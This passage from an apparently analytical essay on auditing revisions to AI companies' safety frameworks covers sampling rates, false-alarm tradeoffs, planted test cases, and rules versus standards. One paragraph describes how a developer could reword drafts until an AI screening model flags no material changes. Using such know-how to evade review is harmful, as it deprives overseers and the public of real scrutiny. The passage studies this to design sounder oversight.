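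At the 30% rate, the auditor finds an average of 1.2 of the four weakenings and has less than a 1% chance of finding all four. If it finds one, it should therefore check everything the drafters have cleared since the anchor version.

Nuclear inspectors check far less than 30%. Under the NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025), they review 7 to 19 of a plant's screenings and evaluations every four years. The rate reported after San Onofre was about 475 screenings a year per reactor, so even 19 is about 1% of a single-reactor plant's four-year total. A random sample of that size would have a 4% chance of including at least one of four disguised changes. Inspectors instead choose changes by risk and complexity, which works better for finding serious engineering errors. But a drafter who disguises a weakening tries to make it look simple, so an auditor of safety frameworks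 should pick at least some revisions at random.

A developer with few revisions may not need sampling. EFCOG's *Comprehensive USQ Process Assessments*, guidance for contractors at US government nuclear sites, suggests checking a larger share of safety screenings where a site produces only a few. An older NRC procedure allowed 86 to 106 hours for at least 18 reviews, or no more than six hours each. After version 3.0, Anthropic made policy revisions at an annual rate of about 11 and Roadmap log additions at about 22. Checking all 33 at six hours each would take about 200 hours a year, or five weeks' work for one person.

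That estimate may be low because it leaves out the full reviews and because NRC regional staff found it difficult to inspect effectively in a single week. But the estimate is small for a company of Anthropic's size. Random checks would be more useful for private annexes, internal interpretations and day-to-day practice, where an auditor couldn't examine everything.

### False alarms and tired reviewers

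Forty revisions a year is therefore a plausible number for one developer. Suppose six of them weaken something. A test that catches 90% of weakenings and clears 80% of the rest will flag about five real cases and seven harmless ones. A stricter or more lenient test would change both numbers:

| Test | Weakenings flagged | Harmless revisions flagged | Weakenings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 60%, clears 95% | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
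| Middle: catches 90%, clears 80% | 5.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Strict: catches 98%, clears 50% | 5.9 | 17 | 0.1 |

If a full review takes three weeks and the reviewers handle one at a time, the middle test keeps them busy for about 37 weeks of the year, 20 of them on harmless revisions. The strict test would need 69 weeks of reviewing a year to catch one more weakening every two years.

Reviewers who mostly see harmless cases may also start approving cases by habit. Suppose they stop 90% of the real weakenings they review under the middle test, which sends them 12 cases a year, but only 75% under the strict test, which sends them 23. They would then stop 4.9 weakenings a year under the middle test and 4.4 under the strict one. These rates are invented, but they show how a stricter test can let more weakenings through.

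Nobody has measured the real rates for safety frameworks. A designer could measure them by planting revisions with known weakenings among the genuine ones and counting how many the reviewers find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Planted cases would also give tired reviewers a reason to keep looking.

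The assumed rate of six weakening revisions in forty may be too low. All twelve revisions that Zhu traced weakened at least one commitment. The sample leans towards large revisions, because it leaves out most of the smaller ones for which Anthropic published redlines. Even so, a test that sent whole documents to full review might clear very few revisions.

The strengthened test avoids this by flagging individual commitments. Zhu also compared versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's policy and found 61 commitments, of which four became weaker, one was new and 56 stayed the same. The redline marked 15 passages, six of them editorial. Full reviewers would have had to examine the four weakened commitments while the rest of the revision went ahead. Screening would have saved little time in the rewrite from version 2.2 to 3.0, where Zhu found 86 material changes, 56 of which weakened, removed or relocated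 a commitment.

AI models could do the first comparison cheaply and without tiring. Zhu ran the same model over the commitments three times, and the runs agreed closely on which changes were material, though they could all share a mistake. A developer could also run the same model on its drafts and reword them until the model flagged no material changes, so a person should read a sample of the changes it doesn't flag.

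The strengthened test sometimes delays honest corrections, though not changes that clearly make a policy stricter. A developer that finds a required test useless may have to wait three weeks to drop it. Some changes are also hard to classify. In Zhu's sample, 54 of 306 changes to existing commitments strengthened them in one respect and weakened them in another, so at least part of each would have to wait. If developers have to wait too often, they will probably save up their changes and publish them together, which makes each revision harder to review.

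### Fixed rules and a catch-all

The strengthened test combines what legal scholars call a rule (the allowance of a tenth) with what they call a standard (the strict reading). Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by whether their content is set before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because drivers know beforehand what it forbids. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what counted as excessive.

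A developer can plan around a rule. If the rule lets a number change by up to a tenth, drafters will choose changes just under a tenth. Duflo and colleagues found a similar pattern under the old arrangement in Gujarat, where many false readings fell just below the legal limit. Adding more questions to the simple test wouldn't solve this. Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard, and a test with forty fixed questions is still a rule that drafters can study before they write.

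A standard is harder to plan around than a fixed rule. As a catch-all, the test could also require full review of any revision that, alone or with other changes, leaves the public less protected than the anchor version did. That would cover tactics nobody has thought of yet. But two honest reviewers could apply the standard differently, and a developer couldn't be sure in advance whether its revision would need full review. The developer also knows much better than the reviewer how burdensome a commitment is, so it can exaggerate the burden when arguing that a change is reasonable.

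Kaplow's analysis of costs favours standards here. Rules cost more to write because someone has to work out the details in advance, while standards cost more each time someone interprets or applies them. Rules are therefore cheaper overall for situations that arise very often, such as driving. Policy revisions are much less frequent, with a handful of developers each making a few dozen a year. Rules written in 2026 might also be a poor fit for the models of 2028.

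A test can combine fixed rules with a catch-all standard. The fixed rules can clear harmless edits quickly, so developers know which changes are safe to make. The catch-all can apply to every other edit, as long as the reviewer has to name the conduct that the new text permits and the words in the anchor version that ruled it out. A developer that guesses wrong about the catch-all loses about three weeks while the full reviewers look at the change. Such an unpredictable standard would be much harder to defend if it carried a fine.

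Reviewers can make the catch-all more predictable by publishing their decisions. If they rule that moving a promise to an editable web page leaves the public less protected, other developers will know to expect the same ruling. With enough decisions, the catch-all will work more like a set of rules, and drafters will look for ways around those too.
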